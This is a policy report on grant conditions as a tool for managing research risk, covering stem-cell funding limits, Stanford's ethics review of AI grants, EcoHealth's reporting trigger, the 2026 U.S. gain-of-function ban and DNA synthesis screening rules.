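An AI funder could copy this design, but it would need to define the risky work more narrowly. Biosafety committees can start from lists of organisms and established laboratory safety levels. A condition that covered all AI research at a university would include a historian who uses a language model to transcribe letters. A more workable condition might cover only projects that train models on hazardous biological data or use more than a set amount of computing power.

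The funder would also need to offer enough money. A university might accept a campus-wide rule to keep hundreds of millions of dollars in federal grants, but would probably refuse one attached to a $200,000 foundation award. For most AI foundations, the realistic place for such a term is a large grant to an independent safety lab, where the funder already pays for much of the work.

Even NIH's draft doesn't apply to a company that takes no NIH money. The agency asked commenters how to encourage such institutions to follow the rules voluntarily.

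### What happened to American stem-cell research

The best evidence on displacement comes from President George W. Bush's restriction on funding for stem cell research, which many scientists opposed. In August 2001 he allowed federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body, but only on cell lines that already existed. The policy did not limit private or state money. A scientist who used federal money for approved lines and private money for new ones had to keep separate laboratories.

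Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured how American research changed by counting the later papers that cited 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells from before the policy. They counted citing papers by American authors separately from those by authors elsewhere. They did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes. That field also took off in 1998, but the policy did not affect it. If American science had been losing ground everywhere, the loss should have appeared in both fields.

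American follow-on research on stem cells fell by about 51% in 2001, relative to research elsewhere and to the trend in the comparison field. The gap was about 59% in 2002 and 2003 and 29% from 2004 to 2007. By 2007, it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

The recovery was uneven. Research at the 25 leading American universities fell by about a third on average and almost fully recovered after 2003. Research at other American institutions fell by 46% on average and recovered only partly. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues dropped in 2001 but showed no effect from the policy after that, while papers with only American authors fell the most. Furman and colleagues think richer universities found other money and some scientists worked with partners in countries with looser rules.

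Private money seems to have arrived before state money. Harvard set up its Stem Cell Institute in 2004, and by 2006 donors had given it about $50 million. Several states promised funds, but New Jersey was the first to pay out research grants, in December 2005. By 2007 states had turned only a limited part of their promises into grants. American output had begun to recover in 2004, so state grants cannot have started the recovery.

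The policy may not have caused the whole fall. Scientists already faced uncertainty after the 2000 election, which may have led some to avoid the field. When Furman and colleagues compared the field with other stem-cell research instead, they found a clear American decline only in 2002 and 2003. They consider this a poor comparison, because scientists who left human embryonic cells could easily switch to animal or adult ones. The study can't provide a displacement rate for the invented example, because it counted citing papers rather than following individual scientists from one funder to another.

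Still, the timing is a warning for AI funders. In 2003 the restriction appeared to have greatly reduced American research, but by 2007 little of that effect remained. Displacement takes time when people have to raise money and build laboratories. It could happen faster in AI, where a team can rent computers and may not need a new building.

Furman and colleagues expect scientists to work around a funding condition most when the field is exciting, other money is available and they disagree with the reason for the condition. The first two are clearly true of AI research, while the third depends on what the condition requires. Many AI researchers would probably accept a short safety test, but they might fight a ban on releasing their models. The 10% in the invented example could be too high for the test and much too low for the ban.

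The results also suggest that a condition constrains poorer institutions more. In AI, the universities with wealthy donors and company partners are probably the ones that can train larger models, so a funder could get good compliance from the laboratories it is least worried about.

### Do grant terms push academics into companies?

AI researchers can leave grant funding by taking a job in industry, but the latest figures on new graduates don't show that more of them are doing so. The number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose by 22% from 2022 to 2024, and the new PhDs took jobs in academia rather than industry, according to a brief summary of the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026). This reverses the earlier pattern, though it presumably describes the additional graduates rather than all of them. The figures cover only new PhDs, so they don't show whether professors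 are leaving.

Pay and computing power are more plausible reasons to leave than grant terms. Coefficient encourages its grantees to ask for larger computing budgets and for higher salaries "to compete for top talent". A researcher who could earn several times as much at a company, with far better computers, is unlikely to decide based on whether a grant requires an annual report.

Whether a grant term leads researchers to move to companies also depends on the kind of term. A researcher who resents a limit on publication would often find a company more restrictive. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. A sharing mandate might push researchers toward companies if they hope to sell what they have built. Grant terms probably play only a small part in most moves at present, especially since few AI grants seem to have demanding safety terms. A funder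 that introduced such terms could learn more by asking departing researchers why they left.

### Whether habits travel with people

Defenders of grant conditions can reply that counting projects misses the conditions' main benefit. Grants pay to train students, some of whom later work at companies. If they learn to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, they may keep doing so when no grant requires it.

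This could substantially increase a condition's effect. In the invented example, the original condition does not cover 70 projects. If former grantees brought the test to just five of them, the number of changed projects would rise from about 11 to about 16.

Human-subjects rules give the argument some support, since universities kept reviewing unfunded studies after withdrawing their promise to the government to do so. But those universities still had review boards, staff and established procedures. A graduate who joins a company brings none of these and has to persuade a manager that the test is worth the delay.

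The evidence on openness is less encouraging. Companies have become more secretive, even though they hire many researchers who learned at university to share methods so that others can check them, which is among the strongest norms in academic science. In 2020, about as many notable models came with open training code as without it. By 2025, developers had made the training code open source for only four of the 95 notable models.

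Commercial pressure probably explains much of the difference, since publishing code can help a competitor, while a quick safety test may protect a company from embarrassment. Habits that place little burden on the employer therefore have the best chance of lasting. Researchers who move into industry might keep running a safety test that takes an afternoon, but they probably wouldn't keep following a rule that delays a release by three months without some other pressure to do so.

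A funder could check this by following its former students for a few years and comparing their work with that of similar graduates whose grants had no such condition. It would have to ask what they actually test, because people who remember the training well may still not use it.

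## Requiring a risk review before money is released

Stanford University runs the best-documented pre-award review in AI research. Since 2020, researchers who win grants from one of its internal programmes have had to complete a review of their project's risks to society before receiving the money. Many said the review had affected their plans. A British funder that asked for similar information on a form got much poorer answers.

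### How Stanford's review works

The money comes from the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Under the Common Rule, the institutional review boards that protect participants in American studies should not consider the long-range effects of applying the research. Much AI research also has no human participants. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) explain in *ESR* that they designed the Ethics and Society Review to fill this gap. They tied it to funding because voluntary checklists and drop-in sessions reach only the researchers who choose to use them.

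Applicants attach a statement of about a page to their proposal. The Ethics and Society Review's later instructions suggest three parts for each risk: a description, a principle that researchers in the field should follow to reduce it, and a design decision that puts the principle into practice. For example, the risk might be that employers use a new sensing algorithm to spy on staff. The principle could be that the people being sensed should have control, and the design decision could be to keep all the data on those people's devices.

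HAI first judges the proposals on merit and sends a faculty panel only those it wants to fund. At least two panelists read each proposal, including one from its broad field and one with a different perspective. They write comments and rate their concern from 1 to 5, though the researchers never see the rating. The panel then meets to discuss the most worrying proposals and decides which teams have to reply.

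The first comments are anonymous, to avoid straining relations between colleagues. A panel chair then handles the exchange. The feedback takes one to two weeks, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* page, and researchers add their replies and commitments to the original statement. The panel then sends its recommendation to HAI, which releases the money. If the panel and the researchers can't agree, HAI's leaders decide.

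One of the larger projects in the first year was to build AI tutors for schools. The panel asked whether the tutors would replace teachers, and whose data would train them. It also worried that a tutor rewarded for keeping students engaged would neglect those most likely to drop out. The panel accepted the researchers' commitments to design the system for classrooms with a teacher present, test it with diverse groups of students and consult experts on educational equity throughout.

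### The first 41 proposals

In its first year, the panel reviewed six large grants and 35 seed grants, which are small awards for early-stage work. It required a reply from all six large-grant teams and ten of the seed-grant teams. It eventually supported all 41 projects, although at least one panellist had wanted to veto several.

Bernstein and colleagues counted the risks that came up in the 35 seed proposals. The table shows the six most common. The panel's column includes only risks the researchers had not mentioned.

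| Risk | Raised by researchers | Added by the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data, participants or users | 18 | 6 |
| Matters for an institutional review board, such as participants' consent | 14 | 6 |
| Leaving affected people out of design and deployment | 13 | 8 |
| Dual use | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society in general | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |

The panel found new risks in 26 of the 35 projects, including 18 of the 25 that it passed without requiring a reply. But panellists offered mitigation strategies in only six cases, pointed to relevant earlier work in four and suggested a collaborator in two. One medical researcher said the hard part was deciding how important a concern was, and that the review hadn't helped with this.

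Researchers on 23 of the seed projects answered a survey afterwards. All were willing to go through the review again, although 37% of those who had not been required to reply to the review would do so only if HAI required it. Overall, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design. Because there were so few responses, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 37% to 77%. If the review had influenced none of the 12 projects that didn't respond, the share would fall to about 38%.

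The interviews suggest a smaller immediate effect. Four of 16 researchers could name a concrete change they had made. Two of these changes were significant, and one team was considering making privacy its main research question. Six others were at an early stage and expected the review to affect their work later. Five reported no change. The last researcher thought the panel's concerns could have changed the project, but the team had already collected the data in question.

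All of this evidence comes from one university and relies on researchers' own accounts. There was no comparison group, and nobody measured the researchers' attitudes before the review. Some had applied to the programme because it included an ethics review, so they were probably more receptive than most. The results are good evidence that researchers will tolerate a review like this and that it sometimes changes a project, but they are weak evidence of how often it does, and they don't show whether the changes prevented any harm.

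The panel also accepted some weak answers about misuse. One team was developing AI to analyse remote-sensing data, such as satellite images, and acknowledged that authoritarian states might use its models for surveillance. It argued that such states already had the resources to collect the data needed to train their own. The panellists objected that naming a possible misuse does nothing to prevent it, but they let the project through without a reply from the team. Another team wanted to sense stress in people at work. After a meeting with a chair, it promised to explain the importance of its privacy protections in every paper from the project. This might influence other researchers, but it wouldn't stop an employer from building a version without the protections.

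### What the organisers changed

By November 2024, the organisers had reviewed more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, worth more than $67 million in total. In a submission to NSF, Stanford HAI (2024) describes what the organisers had learned from five years of reviews, by their count.

Early applicants found the instructions vague, and one engineer said it was very difficult to "poke holes in your own story". The organisers now provide a template with specific questions, such as whose interests the project excludes and what could go wrong if the tool malfunctions. Their instructions also list common risks, with an example principle and mitigation for each. The organisers want panellists to coach researchers rather than referee them, because in the first year panellists tended to write as if they were reviewing a paper.

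The organisers also record the risks in every proposal. Bias came up in 80% of HAI projects, deliberate misuse in 61%, worsening inequality in 60% and loss of privacy in 45%.

Misuse has been the hardest of these risks to deal with. One team proposed an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. The examples in the template helped the team realise that the algorithm could also be used to design poisons. The team promised to publicise the intended uses and monitor how people used the tool, but the panel wanted more. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate, and went back to the panel for help.

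David Magnus, one of the review's chairs, said researchers asking for help with misuse "had no idea of what to do". He and his colleagues therefore wrote a framework for biomedical AI, published in November 2024. It recommends measures such as restricting access to a model, and suggests ways to stop a project whose risks outweigh its benefits, according to Stanford HAI's *Managing Risks in AI-Powered Biomedical Research* (2025). A panel that can find a danger in two weeks may need years to work out what to advise, so a funder starting a review now should collect such guidance before the first proposals arrive.

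A funder should also choose its review panel to match the risks. Stanford's first panel came from nine departments, including anthropology, computer science, medicine and philosophy. That mix is good for spotting bias in a hiring tool, but a funder of research on hacking or pathogens would also need people who know those subjects.

### Nanoscientists and the risk register

Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) required applicants to submit a risk register in a call for nanoscience projects on capturing and using carbon dioxide. The register had to list the innovation's possible effects on health, the environment and society, and state how serious and how uncertain each one was. Peer reviewers read the registers, and the funding panel treated them as a secondary criterion. *Responsible Innovation* (Owen and Goldberg, 2010) reports the results.

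Most applicants listed relatively minor risks, such as laboratory safety. Very few mentioned environmental effects, and none identified a future effect on society. According to EPSRC (2010), they concentrated on dangers they could identify with reasonable certainty, such as the danger to researchers' health from making and handling nanomaterials.

*Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that applicants said in interviews they lacked guidance on how to assess wider impacts and felt "out of their depth", so they weren't necessarily hiding anything. Those who addressed the larger questions had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

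Stanford's applicants made a similar mistake. Fourteen of the 35 seed statements discussed matters for an institutional review board, and early applicants often named a risk only to argue that it was unlikely. But Stanford's panellists wrote back to applicants and could point out a missing risk, and the organisers changed the instructions to require a plan for reducing each risk. The nanoscientists had to fill in the register on their own, and it had little influence on the decision.

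The two trials differ in too many other ways to prove that the conversation caused their different results. Stanford's applicants worked in another field, ten years later, when AI's social harms were already in the news. Still, a funder that can afford a conversation or a longer form, but not both, should probably choose the conversation.

The British trial had a lasting effect on the funder, EPSRC, which adopted a policy on responsible innovation in 2013. *Organisational institutionalisation of responsible innovation* (Owen, Pansera and colleagues, 2021) found that the idea had become well established at EPSRC but had made only limited progress among university researchers.

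### NSF's unfinished requirement

NSF has long asked applicants about their work's effects on society under its broader-impacts criterion, but mainly about the benefits. Prunkl and colleagues point out that applicants have little reason to volunteer risks when the criterion rewards benefits. Some scientists value the criterion because it makes them think about the effects of their work, while others find it confusing or burdensome.

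In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress told NSF to go further and gave it until 9 August 2024 to revise its instructions so that proposals include ethical and societal considerations where these apply. Applicants may describe any "readily foreseeable or quantifiable risks to society" and how they would reduce them, or assert that no such risks are apparent. NSF must consider these statements but decides how much weight to give them. It must encourage, but need not require, grant recipients to update their assessments in annual reports.

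NSF missed the deadline. On 27 August 2024 it issued its *Request for Information on the CHIPS and Science Act Section 10343*, which asked the public how to carry out the law, with replies due by 13 December. Stanford's organisers suggested extending the broader-impacts section to cover harms and adding one or two reviewers to existing panels, which they thought might take less time than creating a separate process. COGR, an association of research universities, urged NSF to define the risks it had in mind and tell reviewers how to judge them. FASEB (2024), a federation of biological societies, proposed expanding researchers' existing ethics training and requiring it for key staff on grants.

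NSF does not appear to have added the requirement to its general instructions since then. It prepared a new edition of its proposal guide for the 2026 fiscal year but postponed it to wait for new government-wide grant rules. In June 2026 it released a draft replacement, much of which anticipated those rules, according to *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG* (Cobb, 2026). By mid-November it had set aside, for now, its plan to align its grantmaking with them (van Deelen, 2026, *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now*).

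The delay matters for AI because NSF's rules apply to far more university research than HAI's do. NSF can already ask for such information in a single programme, as it did by requiring a safety plan in its AI safety call. A general rule would also cover researchers who don't think of their work as safety research.

### Who reviews, and who can refuse

Stanford's reviewers work at the same university as the applicants, which makes meetings easy to arrange, but a panellist may hesitate to criticise a colleague who could later review the panellist's own proposal. The European Union uses outside reviewers. In Horizon 2020, its research programme from 2014 to 2020, applicants completed an ethics checklist and had to explain any issue they declared. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes what followed in two of its main grant schemes. At least two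 independent experts screened proposals in line for funding for ethics issues, although in one scheme the funder's staff first decided which proposals needed screening. Serious or complex cases could then go to a fuller assessment.

This arrangement saves the experts' time for the cases that need them. Its weak point is the first filter, where staff may clear a project because neither they nor the applicant recognised its danger. Stanford's panel found new risks in most of the projects it considered safe enough to pass without a reply, so a quick check can miss many risks.

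Funders outside the United States may be able to use universities' existing ethics committees. *International scope of biomedical research ethics review* (2024) surveyed 22 countries and found that eight require biomedical ethics committees to consider effects on society, 13 permit it, and only the United States prohibits it. A committee that usually examines drug trials would still need training, or new members, to judge an AI project.

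A funder also has to decide whether the panel can refuse a project. At Stanford the panel can recommend refusal, but HAI makes the final decision. Eleven of the 16 researchers interviewed agreed to some degree that the panel should be able to reject an especially problematic proposal, though five of them wanted it to exhaust discussion first. Others, mostly engineers, were more hesitant. One feared that judgements about social good would influence decisions about scientific merit. A researcher in medicine thought a panel that faced no consequences for approving a harmful project should have limited authority to block projects.

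Stanford's panel didn't need a veto to get commitments in its first year, because researchers wanted their money and replying to the panel was the quickest way to get it. This works as long as the panel asks for changes that researchers will accept. If a project can't be made safe, someone has to be able to refuse to fund it, and Stanford's first year doesn't show whether HAI would.

Bernstein and colleagues argue that the review doesn't threaten academic freedom, because researchers who are refused a grant can still pursue the project with other funding. But a team with a dangerous idea could also use other funding to avoid the review.

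### Making the commitments last

A commitment made during the review has more force if it becomes part of the award terms. At NSF this would happen almost automatically, because the proposal is part of the award. A foundation could do it by referring to the researchers' final statement in one sentence of its grant agreement.

The commitment also has to be specific. One team in the first year of Stanford's review initially wrote that it would take privacy seriously, and no funder could tell whether it had kept that promise. A funder can easily check a promise to test a model on data from at least three African countries before publication.

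The organisers originally planned to follow up each year through the researchers' grant reports. Stanford HAI still requires the review, but its current call, *2026 Seed Grants*, doesn't mention this follow-up. The call offers about 25 one-year awards of up to $75,000 and requires a final report on findings, impact, future plans and publications, but it doesn't list what happened to the mitigations. HAI may ask about them separately, but adding them to the list would make sure every team expects the question.

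Without a later check, a review can become a formality, which is one form of paper compliance. In *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) make this complaint about research ethics in general. They think approval has become a "tick box" exercise for some, and they want committees to look at projects again afterwards.

### What a round of 40 reviews takes

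Bernstein and colleagues don't report how many hours their panel worked, but we can make a rough estimate. Forty proposals with two readers each make 80 readings, or five or six for each of the 15 members of the first-year panel. *Primary reviewer notes*, a guide for members of a human-subjects ethics board, gives an expected preparation time of four to six hours per meeting. If Stanford's panellists spent the same, each reading would take 45 to 68 minutes, which seems reasonable for a short proposal and a one-page statement.

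In Stanford's first year, about 40% of projects had to reply, which would be 16 out of 40. The table includes three more hours for each of these, shared between the chair and the two readers, and two hours for the panel meeting. Both figures are guesses.

| Task | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and commenting | 15 panellists × 4 to 6 hours | 60–90 |
| Panel meeting | 15 panellists × 2 hours | 30 |
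| Further exchange | 16 projects × 3 hours | 48 |
| Total | | 138–168 |

This comes to about four hours per project. If the panellists' time were worth $150 an hour, reviewing forty seed grants of $75,000 would cost up to about $25,000, less than 1% of the $3 million total. Large or highly technical proposals would take longer to read, but they also involve more money.

Bernstein and colleagues suggest that staff or junior researchers could sort the proposals first, which might halve the number that faculty have to read. In this estimate, sorting would save 30 to 45 faculty hours, roughly a quarter of the total. The savings would be limited because difficult projects would still need a meeting and an exchange.

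Applicants may spend more time on the process than reviewers do, because everyone who applies has to write a statement, including those who get no money. One engineer described setting aside two hours with colleagues to think of bad uses for their technology. If HAI had 200 applicants and each spent two hours, they would spend 400 hours in total. A funder could ask only the finalists for a statement, but then most applicants would never do the exercise, and the finalists would do it after designing their projects.

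### Harms that nobody can foresee yet

An obvious objection to early review is that nobody knows yet what the research will find. One engineer in the Stanford interviews didn't want a panel to stop research out of worry about "what something could be". The nanoscience trial supports the objection, since applicants could describe the hazards in their own laboratories but not what their materials might do to society. The law on NSF proposals allows for this uncertainty by letting applicants assert that no foreseeable risk is apparent, which someone proposing a new way to train language models could honestly do.

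The usual argument for reviewing risks early is that plans are easiest to change then. James Landay, then associate director of Stanford HAI, gives this reason in the institute's *A New Approach To Mitigating AI’s Negative Impact* (2021). In one small example, the advice came too late because the researcher had already collected the data.

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required authors to discuss the broader impact of their finished papers. Ethics advisers examined 13 papers that had good technical reviews but raised ethical concerns. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on the condition that the authors revise their impact sections or remove problematic datasets. A conference can reject a paper, but only after the researchers have built the system.

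The objection and the reply are both right, but about different risks. A team knows from the start whose data it will use, who will control the system and whether it plans a release, and a panel can improve these decisions with little effort. Sometimes a project's purpose also reveals how people could misuse it, as with the algorithm for predicting toxicity. But nobody can reliably predict what a general-purpose model will be able to do after training, and a longer risk statement won't help with that.

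For such a project, the early review can still set a point at which the team must return. Some of the nanoscience applicants similarly proposed ways to identify impacts as they emerged during the work. An AI team could agree to return to the panel before it releases a model. If this second review took two panellists an hour each, it would add 80 hours to a round of 40 projects, increasing the total review time by about half. Limiting it to the 16 projects that worried the panel in the first review would add only 32 hours, but would miss any project that had looked harmless then.

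## Requiring safety tests, stopping points and incident reports

American funders of pathogen research can require scientists to stop an experiment and report it if the result looks dangerous. In the best-known case, the funder and the recipient disagreed about whether a result had passed the limit, and the heaviest penalty came almost seven years later. AI funders have mostly paid people to study safety tests rather than requiring everyone who builds AI to run them.

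### Buying safety research

NSF's AI safety call, with its compulsory safety plan and validation section, came closer than most to requiring safety tests. In those sections, applicants had to define in plain English what safety meant for the whole system and list the conditions under which it would hold. They then had to propose a way to measure how safe the system was and a rigorous way to check that the measurement worked.

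For example, a team building a warehouse robot might define safety as never hitting a person, and assume the lights are on. NSF wanted pessimistic test conditions, so the team could then test the robot in thousands of simulated warehouses more crowded than real ones.

These requirements applied only to people who had asked for money to study safety. A researcher with an ordinary NSF grant for machine learning did not need a safety plan, however powerful the model. The call also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, so a team could satisfy every requirement without considering how someone might misuse its work. If a system failed its validation, the failure counted as a research finding, and the call's safety sections did not require the team to stop or to warn anyone.

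All of this is sensible for a research programme. But a funder that wants safety tests from researchers who are studying something else has to make testing a condition of their grants, as American agencies have done for pathogen research.

### EcoHealth's tenfold limit

In October 2014, after a series of accidents in federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. It asked scientists who already had funding for such work to stop voluntarily. Biologists call these gain-of-function experiments because they give an organism a new or stronger property. The field had been arguing about them since a dispute in 2011–12 over publishing bird-flu studies.

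The pause affected an NIH grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that studied how viruses pass from animals to people. The grant funded a study of bat coronaviruses, and the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China did part of the work. The researchers planned to build chimeras, viruses that combine the backbone of one bat coronavirus with the spike protein of another. In May 2016, NIH staff told EcoHealth that these experiments might fall under the pause.

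EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, replied that they should not, since nobody had shown that the parent virus could infect people. He also proposed that if any chimera grew more than ten times as well as its parent, the team would stop working with it and immediately tell NIH and the laboratory's biosafety committee. NIH accepted this in July 2016 and put a version of it into the award terms.

As written, this was a good stop-and-report trigger. It set a numerical limit relative to a baseline from the same experiment, and specified what action to take and whom to tell. EcoHealth had also proposed the limit itself, so it had little basis to complain that officials had imposed something unworkable.

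The team infected mice that carried the human version of the receptor the viruses use to enter cells. In the first days, the lungs of mice infected with chimeras contained up to 10,000 times as much viral genetic material as those of mice infected with the parent virus. EcoHealth did not send a separate warning. It later argued that it had measured genetic material rather than live virus, that the difference had disappeared by the end of the experiment, and that NIH had not objected when the result appeared in EcoHealth's April 2018 annual report.

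The next annual report was due in September 2019 but arrived in August 2021. It described an experiment in which mice infected with one of the chimeras became sicker than mice infected with the parent virus. In October 2021, NIH told Congress that EcoHealth had broken the terms of its grant by not reporting the finding right away. EcoHealth said the report was late because NIH's online system had locked it out. In January 2023, the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) faulted EcoHealth for filing almost two years late and NIH for failing to follow up.

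NIH had already ended the grant in April 2020 amid political pressure over the Wuhan laboratory, then reinstated it that summer and immediately suspended it. HHS cut EcoHealth off from all federal funding in May 2024, and in January 2025 it debarred both EcoHealth and Daszak from federal funding for five years. Its reasons included the unreported growth, the late report and EcoHealth's failure to provide the Wuhan laboratory's notebooks. NIH has said that the viruses in these experiments were too distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19 to have started the pandemic.

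The numerical trigger in this case had three avoidable weaknesses. The limit did not specify how or on which day to measure growth. The team that stood to lose its experiment decided whether it had reached the limit. And when the data did arrive in an annual report, NIH apparently had nobody checking them against the limit. I would not conclude from this one case that numerical triggers don't work.

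### From review to prohibition

NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when HHS introduced a pre-award review for experiments likely to create or enhance a "potential pandemic pathogen", one that could spread uncontrollably among people and make many of them seriously ill. The HHS panel reviewed only projects that the funding agency referred to it, and by early 2023 it had reviewed only a few.

A policy issued in May 2024 combined this review with older rules on dual-use research. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research and replace the policy with a stricter one.

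The replacement came out on 28 July 2026. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for work with a biological agent that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if it could also do significant harm to society:

- making the agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror organisms" from mirror-image versions of life's molecules
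- disrupting immunity or making a vaccine less effective
- making the agent resist treatment or evade detection
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating or reviving an eradicated or extinct agent.

*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) points out that the earlier frameworks centred on a limited list of pathogens, while the new one starts from what the research might cause. The new framework can therefore cover an organism nobody has thought to list, but it also leaves far more to judgement.

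Before applying for money, researchers must state in writing whether their project is dangerous gain-of-function research or could become so. If it might, they prepare an initial risk-benefit analysis with a university committee of at least five experts. An agency that wants to fund the project then asks for a full assessment and a plan to prevent the banned outcomes, and sends these to one independent body that serves the whole government. That body should make its recommendation within 90 days where practicable.

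The policy also sets out two situations in which researchers are expected to stop work and report it. If a funded project turns out to have the potential for a banned outcome, the researcher should halt, analyse the risks with the university committee and inform the agency. If the work may meet the definition of banned research, the researcher must halt immediately and notify the agency and the university within 24 hours. Failing to recognise and report such work can lead to the loss of current funding and up to five years without federal life-sciences money. The government may also treat one researcher's violation as the university's.

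Some of these provisions address what went wrong with EcoHealth. The deadline is set in hours, and the independent body may audit up to 25% of the statements in which researchers say their projects are not dangerous. A researcher who wrongly says a project is not dangerous has some chance of being caught, although an audit of the original statement may miss an unexpected result two years into the work.

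But the policy drops the numerical threshold. EcoHealth could dispute whether a virus had grown ten times as well as its parent. A researcher must now judge whether an outcome could have "significant negative societal consequences" and whether experts would expect it to occur with "non-trivial likelihood", and honest virologists could disagree about both.

### What scientists and the government think of it

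Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, said the ways of implementing the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reproduces the opening of the *Science* article that quotes him. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks the government intended to chill infectious-disease research in general. Her practical objection, reported in 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of the article, is that scientists do experiments because they often can't predict the results.

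The 2025 suspensions give critics some evidence. NIH suspended 40 projects that year, and about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics. Others studied antibodies against deadly viruses without using the viruses. All 40 remain suspended, according to 虎嗅网.

The government argues that some experiments are not worth their risks under any safeguards, and that agencies should not judge research they want to fund. Jay Bhattacharya, NIH's director, compared the old system to letting agencies grade their own homework. The policy still allows the development of essential medical products. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology replied that the country should invest in safe facilities and training "rather than taking the risk of prohibiting research", according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of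 foreign collaboration*.

The government is right about the conflict of interest, and an independent body is a good way to address it. The wording does have the problems critics describe, though detailed guidance could partly fix them. Agencies were supposed to issue that guidance within 120 days, in November. On the day of the release, NIH announced only that it was working with the rest of the government on implementation, and no agency appears to have published detailed guidance since. The 2025 suspension stays in force until agencies publish it and the review system exists.

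### An exemption for computers

The policy bans purely computational research, including work that produces software for designing new biological agents, only if a foreign country, institution or person of concern takes part. It also applies once a proposal includes plans to make or modify a dangerous agent, including one designed on a computer. The White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments in AI. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasts this monitoring with the funding ban, which does not generally cover AI in biology.

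The 2024 policy had gone slightly further by encouraging, but not requiring, universities to oversee computational models that could directly help someone design a dangerous pathogen.

There is a good argument for the exemption, because a computer model cannot infect anyone and a rule covering every program that predicts how proteins behave would burden a lot of ordinary medicine. But a model is harder to contain than a laboratory sample, because anyone with a copy can use it in a country where the grant's conditions don't apply. By the time a federally funded team proposes to make a pathogen designed with a model, someone else may already have the model.

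### Making laboratories buy from careful suppliers

A second grant condition applies when laboratories turn a digital design into synthetic DNA. They order the DNA from companies, which can check whether the sequence belongs to a dangerous pathogen and whether the customer is legitimate.

In 2002, scientists announced that they had made poliovirus from chemically synthesised DNA, and by the middle of that decade private groups were writing screening software that DNA suppliers could use voluntarily (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). In April 2024 the White House made screening a condition of funding. Recipients of federal life-sciences money would have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from suppliers that followed a screening framework (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis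 Screening*).

The requirement was due to start on 26 April 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. Nine days later, the same executive order that stopped gain-of-function research required agencies to revise or replace the framework. The new version appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline.

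The new screening policy is much stronger than the old one, which relied largely on suppliers' own assurances. Suppliers must now screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check who their customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. HHS will publish a list of qualifying suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

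Agencies will phase in the DNA screening policy until October 2027. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the penalties resemble those for gain-of-function research and include up to five years without federal funding.

Researchers comply mostly by buying from a supplier on the list. The supplier runs the test, and no virologist has to judge whether her own experiment is too dangerous. An AI funder could copy this arrangement by keeping a list of qualified outside testers and requiring grantees to use one. The funder would have to pay for the tests, and someone would have to do for AI testers what NIST does for DNA screeners.

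A terrorist is unlikely to have a federal grant, so the condition mainly protects the public if suppliers that want federally funded customers decide to screen everyone else's orders too. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks American rules of this kind could spread screening abroad because suppliers want access to the American market. But as NTI notes, a company that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

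Biosecurity experts have also found technical gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warns that someone could split an order into pieces too short to require screening. Gronvall points out that the rule doesn't cover benchtop machines already in laboratories, and Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will have the money to do its part in time. All three still see some value in screening, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026).

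AI also makes screening harder. In 2025, Microsoft researchers and their colleagues showed that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that some screening software failed to recognise them. Software patches caught most, but not all, of the redesigned sequences. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in an open letter asking Congress to require screening by law, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Bills in both chambers would extend screening requirements beyond federal grantees.

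### Testing biological AI models

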